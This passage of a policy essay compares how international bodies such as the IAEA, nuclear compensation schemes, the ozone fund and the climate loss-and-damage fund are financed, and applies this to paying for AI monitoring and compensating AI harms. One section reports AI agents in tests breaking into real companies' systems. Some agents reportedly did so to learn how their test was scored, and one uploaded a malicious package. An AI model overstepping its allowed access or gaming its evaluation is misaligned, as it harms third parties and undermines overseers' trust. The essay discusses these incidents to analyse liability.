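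Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. Over that period, the 14-day wait would add up to a delay of six weeks, and the 90-day wait to about nine months. The delay will be longer if AI help becomes worth much more than it is now, but for each model it can't exceed the wait itself. Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. If he is right about safety, as he may well be, an adequate wait would also postpone more of the benefits.

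Other pauses affect users more directly, since doctors in Malawi and Munich alike have to wait for a better model. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The company used the extra time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

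Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time well. If he is right on both points, a slowdown of that length would delay cures, and many of the people who died as a result would be in poorer countries, where most people live.

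Those countries would not necessarily lose on balance. New medicines often reach them years after rich countries get them, for reasons unrelated to when the medicines were discovered. A country with no incident response team also gains more from extra time than one with a good team. The stronger complaint is that nobody asked them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues that the pace should be set by a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. That would give people in non-host countries a voice, though it is hard to see why a host government would obey.

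A modest form of compensation would be easier to arrange. A developer that withholds a finished model from general release could still give hospitals and cyber-defence teams in poorer countries supervised access to it. This would cost little but carry some risk of leaks.

### Charging by income: the IAEA

The IAEA has more than 180 member countries and pays for its inspections (known as safeguards) out of their compulsory contributions. To set each country's share, it starts from the scale that the UN uses to divide its own budget, which depends mainly on national income, and adjusts the rates because the two organisations have slightly different members. The IAEA used the same method for the scale it proposed in 2025.

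For decades, poorer members paid less for safeguards than this scale implied, under an arrangement called shielding. Under the IAEA rules for 1981 to 1983, a new member on the relief list paid what it would have owed in 1976. This discount grew every year as inflation and a growing inspectorate raised the cost of safeguards. The other members covered the difference through a proportional increase in their own rates, and an IAEA resolution of 1995 kept that principle.

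Suppose safeguards cost $100 million and the shielded members' normal rates add up to 10%, but they pay only $3 million in total (invented figures). The remaining members then have to pay $97 million instead of $90 million, which raises each of their bills by about 8%.

In 2000 the members decided to end shielding within a fixed period, because they wanted what the IAEA resolution calls "permanent and cost-effective arrangements". But three countries did not begin to lose the relief until 2006, and another 110 until 2008, according to an IAEA document from 2009. The scale proposed in 2025 still took the relief into account. If an AI agency gives poor countries a discount, its rules should state the income at which the discount ends, or it may still be negotiating the matter decades later.

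The IAEA has a good formula but is currently short of cash. In June 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that the agency would soon be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) blame its wealthiest members. The United States and China together owe 45% of the budget, or roughly $250 million a year, and both increasingly pay late. Those figures imply a total budget of about $550 million, more than a third of which goes to safeguards.

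A member of the IAEA loses its vote only when its arrears reach two years' worth of contributions, so a large payer can leave the agency short of money for a long time before losing its vote. Meanwhile, the agency's work is growing. In a statement on the 2027 budget, the EU pointed out that safeguards are a legal obligation and will probably need more money.

This is worrying for an AI agency, because the two countries that pay the IAEA late are also the two main hosts of frontier AI. A compulsory formula settles what they owe, which climate finance never did, but it doesn't guarantee that they pay. An AI agency should start with a reserve of at least a year's spending. It could also suspend a late payer's vote after six months instead of two years.

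### Charging by capacity: nuclear compensation

Governments adopted the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage in 1997, and it came into force in 2015. Its fund compensates victims of nuclear accidents rather than paying for inspectors, but its contribution formula comes closest to charging the countries that host a risky technology.

Under Article IV, members contribute in two parts. In the first, each country pays 300 special drawing rights (SDRs, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth roughly $1.40 each) for every megawatt of heat its reactors can produce. A country with a single reactor of 3,000 megawatts owes 900,000 SDRs, or about $1.3 million, for this part. The second part equals 10% of the first part's total, and members divide it according to their UN rates.

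For every $100 that members pay by reactor capacity, they pay $10 by UN rate, so capacity accounts for about 91% of the fund. The drafters exempted only the smallest and poorest countries, those on the lowest UN rate, and only if they have no reactors. New Zealand has no reactors but would still have to pay if it joined, because its UN rate is above the lowest.

They also limited what the biggest hosts owe. When an accident happens in another country, no member's share can exceed its UN rate plus eight percentage points, or slightly more if the members' total capacity grows past a certain size. The United States, whose UN rate is 22%, would pay at most 30%.

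With its present members, the fund would raise low hundreds of millions of dollars after an accident. No accident has triggered it so far, so nobody knows whether the members would pay promptly. But the United States, Japan, Canada and India have all joined, which shows that countries with many reactors can accept a formula that charges them for having reactors. China, France and Russia have stayed out.

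A 2007 law made this arrangement easier for the American government to accept. It requires companies that supply nuclear equipment to cover the American contribution for accidents abroad, so taxpayers don't have to. An AI agreement could similarly let host governments charge their contributions to the owners of large computing centres.

Computing capacity is harder to track than reactor capacity, which is public and hardly changes for decades. A new chip may do several times as much work as the one it replaces, so an AI agency would have to update each payer's share every year. The agency would also use the same register to find dangerous training runs and to send out bills, so anyone tempted to undercount chips to lower their bill would weaken the inspections too.

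This flaw doesn't matter much because the sums are small. If computing centres had to raise $180 million a year, the charge would be less than 0.03% of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies plan to spend on computing clusters in 2026. Companies that hide chips would probably be doing so mainly for reasons other than avoiding this fee.

### Paying other countries' extra costs: the ozone fund

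The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, instead helps developing countries pay to comply. Those countries used little per person of the chemicals the treaty restricts, such as those then common in fridges and spray cans, and had good reason to resist the expense of changing. In 1990 governments agreed to set up the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance in those countries. The drafters of the climate convention used almost the same words two years later, when they promised to cover "agreed full incremental costs".

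Only developed countries have to contribute, and they split the cost according to the UN scale. Governments set the fund's budget three years at a time. The budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million (about $320 million a year), up from $540 million for the previous three years. Budgets since 1991 add up to more than $5 billion. Donors had paid well over 90% of what they owed, at least until the early 2020s.

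The Montreal Protocol has worked unusually well. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. In 2022, scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

People credit the fund partly because its members agreed on what counted as an incremental cost. They drew up a list that included converting factories, buying patents and retraining workers. A fridge maker in India could show what its old production line cost to run and what the new one would cost, and the fund paid the difference. Climate negotiators use the same term, but they have to apply it to far more of the economy and never agreed on such a clear definition.

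Recipients also have power over how the money is spent. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the fund's executive committee. If they have to vote, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can force a decision on the other.

The fund was only part of the reason the phase-out succeeded. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining was attractive even without a grant. Developing countries also got about ten extra years to comply. Without the fund, the phase-out might still have happened, but more slowly.

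Outsiders could also check the results. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and they later used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Air samples can't reveal a secret training run. Outsiders can detect a very large computing centre from its size and electricity use, but they can't tell what its chips are computing. Inspecting sites and persuading countries to allow inspections therefore matter more for AI.

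For AI, this kind of fund would suit the costs that monitoring creates in non-host countries. If Malaysia must record every shipment of advanced chips through its ports, the incremental cost is the extra customs officers and their computer system. Negotiators could draft a list of such items quickly, though agreeing on it might take longer. An AI fund that copies the formula should not also copy the list of recipients. China counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol and has received more from the fund than any other country, so under the same list a leading host of frontier AI would collect money instead of contributing it.

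### Dividing $200 million

Suppose every UN member joins the monitoring agency. They could divide its $200 million by the UN scale alone, or they could follow the nuclear convention and put most of the weight on capacity. With 90% on computing power and 10% on the UN scale, a country's bill is

bill = $200 million × (0.9 × share of computing power + 0.1 × UN rate)

The UN rates are the ones the General Assembly set for 2025 to 2027. The computing shares are Epoch AI's estimates, except for Albania's, which is assumed to be zero. China is included because it is the host whose bill changes in the opposite direction.

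| Country | UN rate | Computing power | Bill by UN scale alone | Bill by the 90/10 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 72% | $44 million | $134 million |
| China | 20% | 10% | $40 million | $22 million |
| Albania | 0.01% | 0% | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The American bill triples, the Chinese bill falls by almost half, and Albania saves $18,000. Non-hosts as poor as Albania have very little money at stake in the choice of formula, while the United States has $90 million a year at stake.

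Under the capacity rule, the United States would pay six times as much as China because it has about seven times as much computing power to inspect. An American negotiator might still ask for the nuclear convention's cap of 30% of the total. That would reduce the American bill to $60 million, and the agency would have to find the other $74 million elsewhere or do without it. If the other members made up the difference, they would again be paying for inspections in the United States.

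The one good argument for a cap is that it reduces dependence on a single country, which is partly why the UN limits any member to 22% of its budget. Under the uncapped mix, the AI agency would get two-thirds of its money from the United States. If Congress refused to pay one year, the agency would have to dismiss most of its staff, whereas under the UN scale it could probably keep operating at reduced capacity.

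### Should non-host countries pay nothing?

The argument for exempting them is that the agency exists because companies elsewhere are building something dangerous, and a country with no frontier developers or large computing centres gives inspectors nothing to inspect. Such a country may already get new models later than others. Collecting $2,000 from Albania could also cost the agency more than $2,000 in paperwork.

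Countries that don't pay may have no say in what the agency does. If the United States covers two-thirds of the budget, its officials may treat the agency as theirs. They could ask it to focus on threats to American infrastructure and put off tests in Kinyarwanda until next year. A non-host country that complained would be told that it was getting the protection for free.

The ozone fund suggests that this needn't happen. Developing countries contribute nothing to it but have half the seats, because the treaty's members agreed to that at the start. A small country's vote in the IAEA's general conference counts as much as America's, although some board seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. In both bodies, members decided voting rights separately from contributions. The World Bank's members tied votes largely to capital, so an AI agency on that model would leave Albania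 with next to no say.

Whatever the formal voting rules, countries have more influence over the agency if they can leave it or have the expertise it needs. Most people who can examine a frontier model in detail work in the United States, China or Britain, and many have worked for the companies they would be inspecting. Hosts could therefore dominate the agency even if every country paid the same. To prevent this, the agency would have to train and hire inspectors from other countries, which would be a sensible use of some of the hosts' contributions.

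Rich countries without a frontier developer are a separate problem. New Zealand's UN rate, for example, is about 0.3%, so it would owe roughly $600,000 under the UN scale and $60,000 under the 90/10 mix. It gets the same protection as everyone else and can easily afford the larger sum, so its lack of a frontier developer is not a good reason to exempt it.

The nuclear convention's rule handles this well. Countries on the lowest UN rate with no large computing centres would pay nothing, and everyone else would pay something, even if only Albania's $2,000. The treaty should give every country, including those that pay nothing, a full vote before any bills go out, because a host that has already paid for two-thirds of an agency will be less willing to share control of it.

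The owners of large computing centres could also pay their fees directly to the agency, as American banks pay their supervisor. The country's share would be the same, but Congress would no longer have to approve the money every year. A hostile government could still forbid its companies to pay, but it would have to do so openly, even though the companies would hardly notice the fees.

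## Should countries harmed by AI be compensated?

Inspectors will miss some dangerous AI models, and countries harmed by them will want money for repairs. Climate negotiators have argued since 1991 about similar claims for "loss and damage", their term for climate harm that neither emission cuts nor adaptation has prevented. Many poorer countries have asked for compensation as money they are owed, but rich countries have agreed only to voluntary help.

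### From an insurance scheme to a voluntary fund

In 1991, while governments were drafting the climate convention, the Alliance of Small Island States proposed an insurance scheme to compensate countries threatened by rising seas, according to The India Forum's *Climate Damage* (2023). Industrialised countries would have paid into it, with half of the contributions based on national income and half on carbon dioxide emissions. The drafters left the scheme out of the convention but listed insurance among the actions governments should consider.

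Loss and damage got its own article in the Paris Agreement of 2015, but negotiators kept the wording ambiguous to help secure the deal. Developed countries also excluded loss and damage from their duty to provide finance, as Climate Funds Update (2026) recounts. In the accompanying decision, governments added that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

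Small states therefore accepted a limit on liability seven years before they got a fund. Governments meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh in 2022 agreed to create the fund, and a year later in Dubai they settled its basic rules and repeated that it did not involve liability or compensation. Developing countries wanted it to be able to spend at least $100 billion a year, but developed countries refused to name any sum and insisted that contributions were voluntary. Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on the fund's board, so they have more influence over who receives the money than over how much is available.

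Governments had pledged $822 million to the loss and damage fund by September 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026), but they had been slow to pay. Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026) reported that in July, donors had yet to sign agreements for $197 million of their pledges and had signed for another $128 million without paying. Together, these two amounts were about two-fifths of the total.

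The fund had $474 million available at that point, and its board set aside $342 million for a first round of grants. Developing countries had already submitted 176 requests worth $2.8 billion, so this round can cover about an eighth of the amount requested. The board's co-chairs warned that the fund could run out of money by the end of 2027.

Countries have differed in how much they pledged and whether they paid. The United States promised $17.5 million and paid it. The United Arab Emirates has no duty to pay under the 1992 treaty but promised $100 million, as much as Germany. It had paid only $15 million by February 2026. Italy promised €100 million but had not signed an agreement.

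*How to Equitably Scale Up Finance for the Loss and Damage Fund* (Aggarwal and Manimaran, 2025) proposes a minimum contribution of 0.08% of national output, which would raise about $60 billion a year. The United States would contribute $22 billion of that, more than a thousand times what it has paid so far. Governments have not adopted the proposal.

### Nepal's claim

On 26 August 2026 a mass of rock and ice broke off a mountainside in the Himalayan border region and sent a flood through Nepal that killed more than 1,400 people. Five days later two Nepali ministers wrote to the fund. Nepal asked for $20 million, the most a country can currently request for one project. Carbon Brief calculated that this would cover 0.7% of the $2.7 billion in damage and losses estimated by Nepal's disaster authority. One of the country's climate negotiators said the money would be "a peanut" for rebuilding.

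The board met on 22 October and provisionally set aside $21.6 million, including $1.6 million for administration. It still has to approve a detailed spending plan, and some members reportedly said that the grant should not set a precedent, according to Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance*. Arasu's *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (2026) called this the fund's first payout. But five days after the decision, the fund had not paid any country, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026). The money was still only a promise in mid-November, according to the Associated Press' *At COP31, Nepal pushes for billions to help disaster survivors* (2026). Nepal then left that month's climate conference with nothing more, according to Bittle's *Nepal hoped for flood aid at COP31. It got nothing*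 (2026).

Eight weeks, though quick for an international board, is far too slow for a hospital that has lost its patient records to an AI-assisted attack and needs experts the same day. An AI fund would need staff who could release a small sum immediately and leave the board to decide on the rest. Nepal also did better with other donors at home and abroad, who had given it about $102 million by the end of September.

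### What the International Court of Justice decided

Nepal's government describes its claim as a matter of legal and moral liability, not charity, according to the Lowy Institute's *Nepal’s floods will test whether loss and damage funds can actually work*. The claim has some legal support from a July 2025 advisory opinion by the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, on what states owe each other over climate change.

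The judges held that states must take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to the climate, under customary law as well as the climate treaties. Reasonable care includes regulating private companies. A state that breaches these duties may have to end the breach, repair the damage or pay compensation. The judges applied the ordinary rules of state responsibility to loss and damage, so a state that has broken the law probably can't avoid these consequences by citing the sentence from Paris.

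However, the advisory opinion is not binding, and the judges did not find any particular country at fault. They also said that a claimant must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between a state's wrongful act and the harm. They accepted that this link is harder to prove for climate damage than for local pollution, but not impossible. They said it must be assessed case by case, and they gave no method for dividing responsibility for one flood among many emitters.

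Arasu cites an analysis of Nepal's flood by the research group World Weather Attribution, which found that warming had thinned glaciers and thawed the frozen ground that held the mountainside together. Sceptics blame geology, and say that so many people died because of recent building along the river. A future court could accept both accounts, and would then have to decide how much of the damage came from warming and how much of the warming came from one country's unlawful conduct. If it ordered one country to pay a tenth of the $2.7 billion, Nepal would receive $270 million, more than 13 times what it asked the fund for.

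Civil society groups have tried to use the opinion without going to court. They told the fund's board that the opinion clarifies developed countries' duty to cooperate, including by paying for loss and damage, according to the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *What happened at the seventh meeting of the Board of the Fund*. So far the argument has not raised much money.

The opinion concerns the climate, but the duty to prevent serious harm across borders is older and broader. A government that let a company test hacking agents without proper containment might also breach that duty. No court has yet ruled on such a case.

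### When the developer is known

When Mottley said in Bridgetown that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, she also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the developer's models in an emergency. allAfrica reported that she wanted the right to stop using a model to be "a condition of the sale".

A buyer can insist on such a condition, and the same contract could include a promise to pay for damage. But the agent that hacks the bank may belong to a company the bank has no dealings with. Barbados can't switch off a model in an American data centre, and the bank would have no contract to enforce, so it would need a law that let it claim compensation from the company.

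Such an attack is realistic. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

Anthropic described four more cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

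Unlike a storm, each of these attacks can be traced to a single company, which built the model and was responsible for the test. A victim would have a good argument for negligence, especially when the company's own mistake had put the model online. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A ruling for California could help later claimants, but it would not by itself compensate anyone in Barbados.

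Tracing harm to a developer is still not automatic. The public knows the details of Anthropic's four cases because Anthropic published them. A Barbadian bank might trace an attack only to a rented server in Virginia. In one of the four cases, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where anyone in the world could have installed it. Developers should therefore have to keep records of such incidents and report them to every affected government, because otherwise a right to compensation would mostly help victims of the more honest companies.

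### When criminals download the model

Suppose instead that a gang downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and uses it to empty accounts at the same bank. The police may never find the gang. If they recover its attack software, they may not be able to tell which model wrote it, because the gang ran the model on its own computers and the developer has no record of how the gang used it.

Even a developer that the police could identify would have a defence. It could argue that the gang chose the target and removed the safeguards, and that another model might have worked just as well. It could also blame the bank for poor security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people who use AI agents, some of them with cheap open models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*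 (November 2026). But the centre found the attacks faster and cheaper rather than new, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. It is fair to hold a bank in London to that standard, but harsh to apply it to a clinic in a country without an incident response team.

This case looks much more like climate change, because several developers have made attacks easier and nobody can say whose model made the difference. Courts have occasionally let victims sue without identifying which company harmed them. In 1980 California's supreme court allowed such a suit by women harmed by a drug their mothers took in pregnancy, who couldn't tell which company had made the pills. Each company's share of the damages depended on its share of the market.

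A court could divide the damage from open models by number of downloads, but I would not recommend this because it would probably hurt poorer countries. The drug companies had all sold the same harmful product, whereas open models mostly do useful work, some of it for ministries that can't afford anything else. Developers who had to pay for every misuse would probably stop releasing them. It would be better to hold developers liable only if they released a model without reasonable tests for dangerous abilities. Many victims would then have nobody to sue, so their compensation would have to come from somewhere else.

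### Three ways to pay

Governments could set up a solidarity fund like the one for loss and damage, make developers liable in foreign courts, or require developers to buy insurance. The bank would fare very differently under each:

| Route | Who pays | A developer's test agent hacks the bank | Criminals use an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidarity fund | governments, if they choose | a small grant, without proof of fault | a small grant |
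| Liability | the developer | possibly the full loss, after a lawsuit | probably nothing |
| Compulsory insurance | developers, through premiums | the loss up to the policy's limit | nothing, unless an industry fund pays |

A solidarity fund can compensate a country without anyone having to prove who was at fault. Nepal would have waited years for a court to decide what the board decided in eight weeks. But a careless developer pays nothing, so the fund gives it no extra reason to be careful. The climate version also has too little money to cover more than a small fraction of the damage.

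Liability gives developers a reason to take care, but only large victims can easily use it. Imagine a clinic that has lost $400,000 and needs $500,000 for American lawyers and technical experts. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, so the clinic would end up poorer even if it were certain to win. A bank that has lost $30 million, with a 40% chance of winning and $2 million in costs, can expect to gain about $10 million and will probably sue. (These figures are invented.)

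Compulsory insurance can solve part of this problem, and the best model comes from oil tankers. Under two 1992 treaties, the owner of a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must be insured and, with a few exceptions, must pay for pollution damage even if the crew was not careless. Victims can claim directly from the insurer in the courts of the country where the damage happened, and other member countries must recognise those courts' judgments. If the owner can't pay, or the damage exceeds the owner's limit, further compensation comes from an international fund, which is financed by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea.

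The fund can also pay when nobody knows which ship spilled the oil, as long as the victim proves that it came from a ship. An AI version could pay a bank that proved an AI agent had carried out the attack, even if the bank didn't identify the model. Developers, including those that give their models away, would finance the AI fund through a levy on large training runs.

Governments could enforce the insurance by keeping uninsured developers out of their markets. In Bridgetown, President Macron of France argued for a similar condition, that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can enter a market.

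Insurers would resist unlimited cover, because one flaw in a popular model could hurt thousands of customers on the same day. They also dispute large claims. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck on the grounds that the attack was an act of war, and Merck spent years in court. An AI agreement would need clear exclusions and public money above the insurers' limit, as nuclear compensation schemes have.

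The climate record supports compulsory insurance backed by an industry fund more than the other two routes, but only indirectly. It shows that a voluntary fund stays small even when a disaster is severe and the victims did little to cause it. It is much weaker evidence of how liability or insurance would perform, because governments disclaimed liability in the Paris decision and never tried the islands' scheme. The tanker treaties are better evidence that insurance can work. In any case, small states should refuse to give up liability claims for AI harm in return for a fund with no guaranteed income, which is roughly the bargain they got on climate.

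### What stands in a small state's way

A country seeking compensation needs to gather evidence before it hires a lawyer. Chhetri (2026), in *Nepal needs its own evidence for post-flood climate justice*, argues that Nepal needs more research and data of its own to make strong claims. For harm caused by AI, gathering evidence would take a team that can, for example, copy a bank's logs before someone wipes the machines. Several small states could share such a team, and a fund that can afford only one thing should pay for that team first.

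Winning a case at home may not get the bank any money either. If a Barbadian court ordered an American or Chinese developer with no property in Barbados to pay, the bank would have to ask a court in the developer's home country to enforce the order. The tanker treaties remove this obstacle between their members, but the United States never joined them, and China's membership of the oil fund covers only Hong Kong. A similar AI treaty would be of little use to the bank without the United States and China, the two main host countries.

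Barbados could instead bring a case against the host government. But the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states accept its authority. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s and China does not give it, so in most cases either could decline to appear.

States have sometimes agreed to pay for damage that a private company caused across a border. In the 1930s, Canada accepted arbitration over fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State, and it paid compensation. But the complaint came from the United States, which Canada could hardly ignore. Barbados would have less leverage if it made the same request of the United States, because it has only about 280,000 people and very little that an American company needs.

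## Can poorer countries bargain over AI as they did over climate?

Barbados has little leverage over an American AI company, but small and poor countries have won concessions from much richer ones in climate talks. They could do this because rich countries can't stop climate change on their own and UN climate decisions need broad consent.

### Why rich countries needed a deal

The countries that count as developing under the 1992 treaty, including China, now produce roughly two-thirds of the world's greenhouse gases. If rich countries cut their emissions to zero and other countries continued as they are, the planet would keep warming.

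Many developing countries have turned this into an offer. Their national plans under the Paris Agreement set one target that they will meet alone and a stricter one that they will meet with outside help. In 2022 Indonesia promised to keep its 2030 emissions about 32% below a projected level, or 43% below it with international support. Donors who want the extra cut have to help pay for it. But Indonesia made the projection itself, which gave it a reason to set the level high.

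Malawi, by contrast, emits so little that doubling its emissions would barely affect the global total. Its influence comes from the way the climate talks make decisions. Governments never agreed on a voting rule for the climate convention, so they decide by consensus, which normally means that a decision passes only if no country formally objects. A few governments can therefore hold up a text that everyone else wants.

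Poorer countries can block a text, but they can't make anyone pay. Under the climate convention's draft rules, an item that governments fail to finish goes onto the next session's agenda, as Chatterjee and Kung (2026) explain in *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. Chairs also have some freedom to overlook an objection. In Baku in 2024, the conference president declared the new finance goal adopted before India's delegate could speak. The delegate then called the document "little more than an optical illusion".

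### The Baku goal and the pledges that followed

In the last two days of the Baku talks, developed countries raised their offer from $250 billion to $300 billion a year by 2035. Delegates from the poorest countries and small islands also walked out of a meeting in protest in those two days. Holding out probably gained developing countries something, but they had asked for $1.3 trillion, and the agreement only called on everyone to help reach that figure.

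The new goal is also less generous than it looks. To reach $300 billion in 2035, climate finance would have to grow by about 7.4% a year from $136.7 billion in 2024. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, that $300 billion will be worth about $230 billion in 2024 money. Governments may also count all of the development banks' climate lending towards the new goal, whereas the OECD's total for the old one left out the part backed by developing countries' own capital. The main negotiating group of developing countries, the G77 and China, still called the sum insufficient a year after Baku, according to IISD's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025).

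The "Baku to Belém roadmap" set out ways to raise the $1.3 trillion, but governments did not negotiate it and it is not binding (Carbon Brief, *COP30*, 2025). Worldwide climate spending reached $2 trillion for the first time in 2024, but funding was still far short of both Baku goals (Thwaites, *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31*, 2026).

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and other donors have been slow to make new promises. Most of their earlier pledges ran out in 2025. Gabbatiss found that only five countries had announced new multi-year pledges by November 2026, and that Britain was the only major donor among them. Germany, France and Japan had no new plans, and nobody expected any from the United States. Public pledges for the next few years come to $11.7 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. (The article gives these sums in dollars in one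 passage and in pounds in another. Dollars are almost certainly right, because it also puts governments' direct finance in 2024 at £43.9 billion, and the OECD's figure is $43.9 billion.)

Germany can still spend money it hasn't pledged, and in the past some donors exceeded their pledges while others fell short. Direct government finance is about a third of the total, so a 70% fall in it would cut the total by less than a quarter if development banks and private investors kept lending. Finance would still be falling when it should be rising.

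Experts who spoke to Gabbatiss blamed wars, tight budgets and the rise of the far right. These causes mostly lie in donors' domestic politics, where a negotiator from Malawi has very little influence. Developing countries had enough bargaining power to secure a climate finance target in Baku, but they have not got donors' parliaments to pay.

### What failed in Antalya

Developing countries asked for new money at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Turkey presided and Australia ran the negotiations. Together they proposed an "Antalya Pact", a general political text in addition to the conference's technical decisions.

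According to *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026), the draft reaffirmed the aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C and included a goal of raising electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035. It did not mention moving away from fossil fuels, which governments had agreed to do in Dubai in 2023.

The draft was also weak on finance. It included a promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035 but no sum or baseline, and negotiators had dropped a proposal for at least $120 billion a year. Guterres had warned earlier in the conference that even a tripling would meet less than a third of vulnerable countries' needs, as Global Issues' *COP31* (2026) reported.

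At least 32 countries rejected the pact, including the EU, Britain and some climate-vulnerable states, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). If that count lists the EU's 27 members separately, as seems likely, only a handful of other governments joined them. Newspapers had reported a much larger revolt because about 130 countries had backed a letter asking for the Dubai language. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), an eyewitness account by Jen Iris Allan, points out that signing a letter is easy for a delegation, and that far fewer countries objected in the hall.

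Countries were giving two explanations for the failure before the session ended. The EU, Panama and some island states said the pact failed because it did not mention fossil fuels. The African Group, which speaks for 54 countries, blamed rich countries that had not paid what they promised. Allan saw the EU's delegation walk out to the cameras while other countries were still speaking, so the EU's explanation reached the public first.

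Chatterjee and Kung put most of the blame on the EU. They say the EU told the hosts it would reject any outcome without a roadmap for leaving fossil fuels, although more than 100 developing countries did not support that demand. They rely partly on unnamed sources and write for the Third World Network, which generally takes developing countries' side. But Allan's account supports them on the important point that the African Group could accept the pact, despite objecting to parts of it.

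So most of the countries waiting for money were not the ones that stopped the deal. Finance may still help explain why the text was so weak. Some commentators quoted by Carbon Brief blame oil-rich states, and others blame Europe's reluctance to offer more climate finance. A better offer might have won support from African countries for stronger wording on fossil fuels, though probably not from Gulf oil exporters. At the previous conference, in Belém in 2025, consultations that covered rich countries' finance duties also ended in a decision without a fossil fuel phase-out, according to IISD's *Challenging COP 30 talks elude consensus on fossil fuels deforestation*.

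Governments at the conference still adopted many technical decisions, including one on a work programme for climate finance, though Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes several of the outcomes as fairly limited or procedural.

### Did the missing money destroy trust?

People who cite climate finance as a warning often say that the missed $100 billion target destroyed trust between rich and poor countries. *Bonn climate talks* (Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that many diplomats at the June 2026 session lamented that trust in the UN process had weakened, and that finance was one of the greatest sources of tension.

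But the shortfall of 2020 does not seem to have destroyed trust, because governments kept reaching agreements afterwards. They agreed to create a loss and damage fund in 2022, to move away from fossil fuels in 2023 and to set a new finance goal in 2024. Countries that had waited for the $100 billion let each decision pass.

The late payment's effect on trust is also hard to separate from the effects of other grievances. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, aid has fallen sharply, and developing countries object to the EU's carbon charge on imports. A diplomat who says that trust has weakened may have any of these in mind.

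"Damaged" is therefore a fairer word than "destroyed". The damage probably shows in what developing countries now ask for. In Antalya the African Group complained that the adaptation promise lacked "a clear baseline or monetary figure", a complaint one would expect from governments that had spent years arguing over what counted towards the $100 billion.

Host countries that broke a promise on AI would probably face the same kind of suspicion. That suspicion would harm them less, because no AI decision that matters to them needs the consent of 54 African countries.

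### Three ways that efforts combine

How much one country needs another depends on what they are trying to achieve together. A public good is something that is available to all and that one person can use without leaving less for others, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues put it in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A stable climate is one example. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that people's efforts combine differently for different public goods. Scott Barrett applied the idea to countries in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*

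For some public goods, only the total effort matters. Limiting climate change is mostly like this, because the atmosphere responds to the sum of everyone's emissions. For other goods, the best single effort is enough. If one country deflects an asteroid, for example, everybody is safe.

For a third kind, everyone's protection depends on the weakest link. Hirshleifer imagined an island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest section, however high the others are.

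Suppose three countries make efforts of 10, 4 and 1:

| How efforts combine | Protection for everyone | Result | If the smallest effort rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | the sum of the three | 15 | 16 |
| Best single effort | the largest | 10 | 10 |
| Weakest link | the smallest | 1 | 2 |

The last column shows how much the other countries gain from the smallest country's help. They gain a little when the outcome depends on total effort, nothing when it depends on the best single effort, and a great deal when it depends on the weakest link.

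Barrett's main example of a weakest link is smallpox, whose last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Rich countries had eliminated the disease at home but remained at risk while it survived anywhere, so they had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in the poorest places. Even so, outsiders covered only about a third of the roughly $300 million that eradication cost, and the countries with the disease paid the rest. A country that is the weakest link usually wants the protection badly itself, which limits what it can charge for cooperating.

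### Which kind is AI safety?

AI safety includes all three kinds:

| Part of AI safety | What counts most | Whom host countries need |
|---|---|---|
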